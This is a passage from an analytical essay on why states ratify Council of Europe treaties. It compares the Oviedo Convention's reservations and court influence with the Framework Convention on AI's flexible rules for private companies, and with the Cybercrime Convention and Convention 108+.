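A state whose law conflicts with the Oviedo Convention can still join, because Article 36 allows reservations for such laws. Six of the 31 parties have made one, according to the Council of Europe's chart: Armenia, Croatia, Denmark, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye.

Denmark ratified the Oviedo Convention with a reservation that let it keep a conflicting law. Under Article 20, doctors may take regenerative tissue, such as bone marrow, from a child who cannot consent only if the recipient is the child's brother or sister. Danish law also let a child donate to a parent. Denmark argued that in very rare cases no other treatment was realistic, that the only risk to the child came from the anaesthetic, and that without the operation the child might lose a parent. Croatia and Norway later made reservations on the same point.

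Türkiye's law is instead stricter than the Convention, since it prohibits taking tissue from anyone who cannot consent. Türkiye probably didn't need a reservation, because Article 20 permits such donations but doesn't require any party to allow them. In some Swiss cantons, doctors could decide on treatment for patients who lacked both the capacity to consent and a legal representative. Switzerland used one of its reservations to keep those rules until a revision of its civil code took effect.

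The United Kingdom could have done the same for its 1990 Act on embryo research. The treaty gives the ban on creating embryos no special protection from reservations. Article 26 shields some provisions from restrictions, including Articles 14 and 20 but not the embryo ban. Even so, Armenia has a reservation to Article 14, and the other five states have reservations to Article 20.

A reservation is less useful to a country whose law is still changing, because it cannot cover laws passed after ratification. In 2015 the United Kingdom legalised mitochondrial donation, a treatment that replaces faulty genetic material in an egg or embryo with a donor's. A daughter born this way can pass the donor's material on to her own children, so the treatment arguably breaches Article 13, which forbids interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants. If the United Kingdom had ratified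 in the 1990s, it would have had to decide whether the treatment breached Article 13 before legalising it. This limit on reservations is a better legal reason for staying out than the 1990 Act, but no minister gave it in the written answers to parliament.

The first premise is therefore weak. Six states joined despite conflicting laws, although most of their reservations concerned narrow points of transplant law, and none was as contentious as creating embryos for research. Germany could have kept its stricter rules, so its dispute was not about a conflict of laws. No government in either country wanted to join enough to accept the political trouble. If that is why they stayed out, the AI Convention may face the same problem despite its softer rules, because they remove legal conflicts without giving governments a reason to hurry.

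### Why the AI Convention is easier to join

The negotiators set out to write a treaty that many countries could accept. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with participants, describes a choice between depth (precise, demanding rules) and breadth (wide membership). Germany, France, Spain and several other EU states preferred breadth, as did the European Commission. They could accept a weak treaty because the AI Act would apply in the EU regardless. So Germany, where critics had found the Oviedo Convention too permissive, favoured a looser text this time.

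The presence of non-European countries had a similar effect. Hernández Ramos, who was chairing the drafting committee when he wrote *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention* (2025), explains that some established European legal ideas, including the idea that fundamental rights can also apply between private parties, had no place in the legal systems of countries such as the United States and Japan. The countries could agree on general principles, but not on detailed rights.

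They also removed national security from the treaty's compulsory scope. According to Hoxtell, American officials had wanted to include it, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The European Commission had no mandate from the EU's member states to agree, and the Americans gave way.

Disagreement over private companies nearly made the negotiations fail. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working for them, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported it. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover all companies unless a state opted out. The committee worked by consensus, so it needed a formula both sides could accept. It found one only on the evening of 14 March 2024, the last day of its talks.

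The result was the choice in Article 3 of the AI Convention. A party can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The Dutch treaty database has three such declarations:

| | Choice for private companies |
|---|---|
| Norway | Apply the treaty's principles and obligations |
| EU | Apply them through the AI Act to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU |
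| Ukraine | Take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify |

Ukraine's option gives it considerable discretion. Stoyanova points out that the treaty's explanatory report allows administrative and even voluntary measures and does not necessarily call for new legislation. She finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two options.

A party can also amend its declaration at any time, whereas it cannot add an Oviedo reservation after ratifying. The AI Convention's near-total ban on reservations therefore constrains governments little, since they can choose, and later change, how they deal with companies. The second premise is wrong about legal obstacles, because a government would struggle to find a provision of the AI Convention that its existing law directly contradicts.

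### What the flexibility costs

Critics reply that the negotiators secured wide membership by weakening the duties. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), Ævarsdóttir (2024) called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole", since companies develop and use many AI systems. She accepted that the negotiators had to accommodate very different legal systems, but wanted all member states to apply the treaty to companies in full when they ratified. The Assembly also regretted the unequal treatment of public and private bodies.

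The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) objected more broadly that such general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently, which would defeat the aim of a common legal framework.

Hernández Ramos defends the compromise as much better than no agreement, because other laws, such as the AI Act, can regulate companies in more detail. Stoyanova argues that abstract wording does not necessarily mean weaker obligations, since parties must keep AI consistent with human rights law, which is itself binding. Both arguments work well for the EU but are less convincing for a country that has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on voluntary measures. Ratification there might change very little for companies. The number of parties is therefore a poorer measure of success for the AI Convention than for the Oviedo Convention, whose parties accept specific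 prohibitions unless they enter a reservation.

### Why ratification is slow anyway

Although the treaty seems easy to accept, only the EU has ratified it. This is partly because general duties can still require a lot of administration. For example, oversight bodies need enough powers, expertise and resources, and people whose rights an AI system has violated must be able to complain to an authority. Hoxtell warns that smaller states may lack the resources for effective oversight, and several of the signatories are very small.

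The politics have changed too. Hoxtell found that concerns about economic competitiveness and national security had overtaken the early enthusiasm for binding international rules. He still thought the treaty would probably enter into force, but was less sure that it would attract enough parties to have a noticeable effect.

Governments also gain little by ratifying early. The treaty creates no new human rights, and a country can adopt the same policies without joining. The main benefit is a say in the rules of the Conference of the Parties, since only parties will write them. Hernández Ramos expected this to produce a "wave" of ratifications after the first one. Five months after the EU ratified, no state had followed. Many parliaments need longer than that to approve a treaty, so he may still be right, but the prospect of a vote in the conference has evidently not made any government rush.

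The Oviedo record is most useful here as a warning that a treaty without serious opponents can remain unratified for years if nobody in government needs it, as the British answers suggest.

### What a treaty can do in states that have not joined

The Oviedo Convention has had some influence even in countries that are not party to it, through the European Court of Human Rights. Stoyanova notes that the Court commonly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all 46 members. According to the Council of Europe's *Relevant caselaw of the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR)*, the Court first made major references to the Oviedo Convention in two 2004 judgments, *Glass v. the United Kingdom* and *Vo v. France*, both against countries that were not party to it at the time.

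The first case concerned David Glass, a severely disabled boy. Hospital doctors gave him diamorphine, a strong opioid, over his mother's objection and without the court permission that British law required to override her. The European Court of Human Rights (2004) ruled against the United Kingdom. In April 2005 the head of the National Health Service reminded its senior managers when doctors need to go to court, according to the Council of Europe's *Glass v. the United Kingdom*.

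But the Oviedo Convention did not decide the case. The judges considered British rules on consent consistent with its standards and found a violation because the doctors had not followed British procedure.

The European Court of Human Rights referred to the convention again in *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007). Natallie Evans wanted to use frozen embryos that she had created with her former partner, who had since withdrawn his consent. British law let either of them withdraw consent until the embryos were implanted. The Court cited the Oviedo rule that a person may withdraw consent at any time, and it upheld the British law.

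In both cases the Oviedo Convention and British law agreed. The judgments are therefore good evidence that the Court consults the treaty in cases against non-parties, but poor evidence that it would use the treaty to impose a rule that a country had rejected, such as the ban on creating embryos for research. Incomplete ratification may make the Court even less likely to do so, because it gives states more discretion on questions that divide European countries, as it did in *Evans*, and a treaty that a third of the Council's members have not ratified is weaker evidence of agreement.

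The Court could use the AI Convention in a similar way, though its role would be less formal than under the Oviedo Convention. Article 29 of the Oviedo Convention lets a party's government, or a committee of the parties, ask the Court for an advisory opinion on what the treaty means. The AI Convention has no such procedure and leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means. Hoxtell still expects the AI Convention's principles to give national judges, and indirectly the Court, clearer benchmarks for applying existing human rights law to AI.

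### Developers outside the Court's reach

The Court's influence helps less with AI than with medicine. A patient and a hospital are usually in the same country, so a judgment against that country can change how the hospital works. Many of the largest AI developers are in the United States or China, and the Court can hear cases only against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

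If an American company's AI system harmed someone in Britain, the victim could not bring a case against the company in the European Court of Human Rights, but could argue there that the United Kingdom had failed to protect them. As Ævarsdóttir notes, the Court's case law already obliges states to protect people from human rights abuses by private parties. The EU can act more directly, because its AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU, whether or not their home country has joined the AI Convention. Neither route lets Europeans decide how a foreign company trains or tests a model that it uses only in its own country.

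For this reason the third premise is stronger for the AI Convention than for the Oviedo Convention. Hoxtell considers it "highly unlikely" that the United States will ratify under the Trump administration, and warns that without major players from outside Europe the treaty could become "a purely European instrument with global aspirations". China did not take part in the negotiations, so it could join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, with the unanimous agreement of the existing parties.

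Even if the United States joined, the gap might remain. It insisted on the choice in Article 3 so that it would not have to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies. If it ratified and took "other appropriate measures" instead, its largest developers might have to change little.

### Two other treaties

The Oviedo Convention is only one of more than 220 Council of Europe treaties, and two others deal with subjects closer to AI. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime covers computer crime and electronic evidence. Convention 108+ is the organisation's 1981 data protection treaty as amended by a 2018 protocol, which will take effect once enough countries have ratified it.

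| | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed | Entry into force | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention | April 1997 | 5 | After 2 years and 8 months | 31 |
| Cybercrime Convention | November 2001 | 5 | After 2 years and 7 months | More than 75 by 2025 |
| Convention 108+ | October 2018 | 38 | Not in force after 7 years | More than 30 by 2025 |

Convention 108+ looks like the least successful of the three mainly because its threshold for entry into force is so high. It originally needed ratification by every party to the 1981 treaty, and since October 2023 it has needed 38 ratifications. It gained more than 30 in its first seven years, whereas the Oviedo Convention gained 17 in the same period. The AI Convention needs only five, so a long wait for it to enter into force would be a worse sign than it is for Convention 108+.

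The Cybercrime Convention is the more instructive comparison. It has the same threshold for entry into force as the AI Convention, and states took about 28 months to meet it, as they did with the Oviedo Convention. The AI Convention will have been open for signature that long in early January 2027. But the Cybercrime Convention then kept gaining parties, including well beyond Europe. The United States ratified it in 2006, Germany in 2009 and the United Kingdom in 2011, although all three had signed on the opening day in 2001.

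It achieved this with much more specific rules than the AI Convention's. Parties must criminalise particular acts, such as breaking into a computer system, and give their police certain powers to collect electronic evidence. In return, they can ask one another for help with evidence held abroad, which investigators often need. The AI Convention offers nothing as useful. Its parties promise to cooperate and exchange information, but a government loses little by staying out.

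This suggests that a treaty's practical benefits may matter more for ratification than how light its obligations are. Slow ratification in the AI convention's first two years is also weak evidence of failure, since Germany took more than seven years and the United Kingdom more than nine to ratify the Cybercrime Convention, which both now use. Three treaties are too few to establish a pattern, particularly as the Cybercrime Convention is one of the Council of Europe's best-known successes. A fairer test would compare all the organisation's treaties by subject, strictness and practical benefit.
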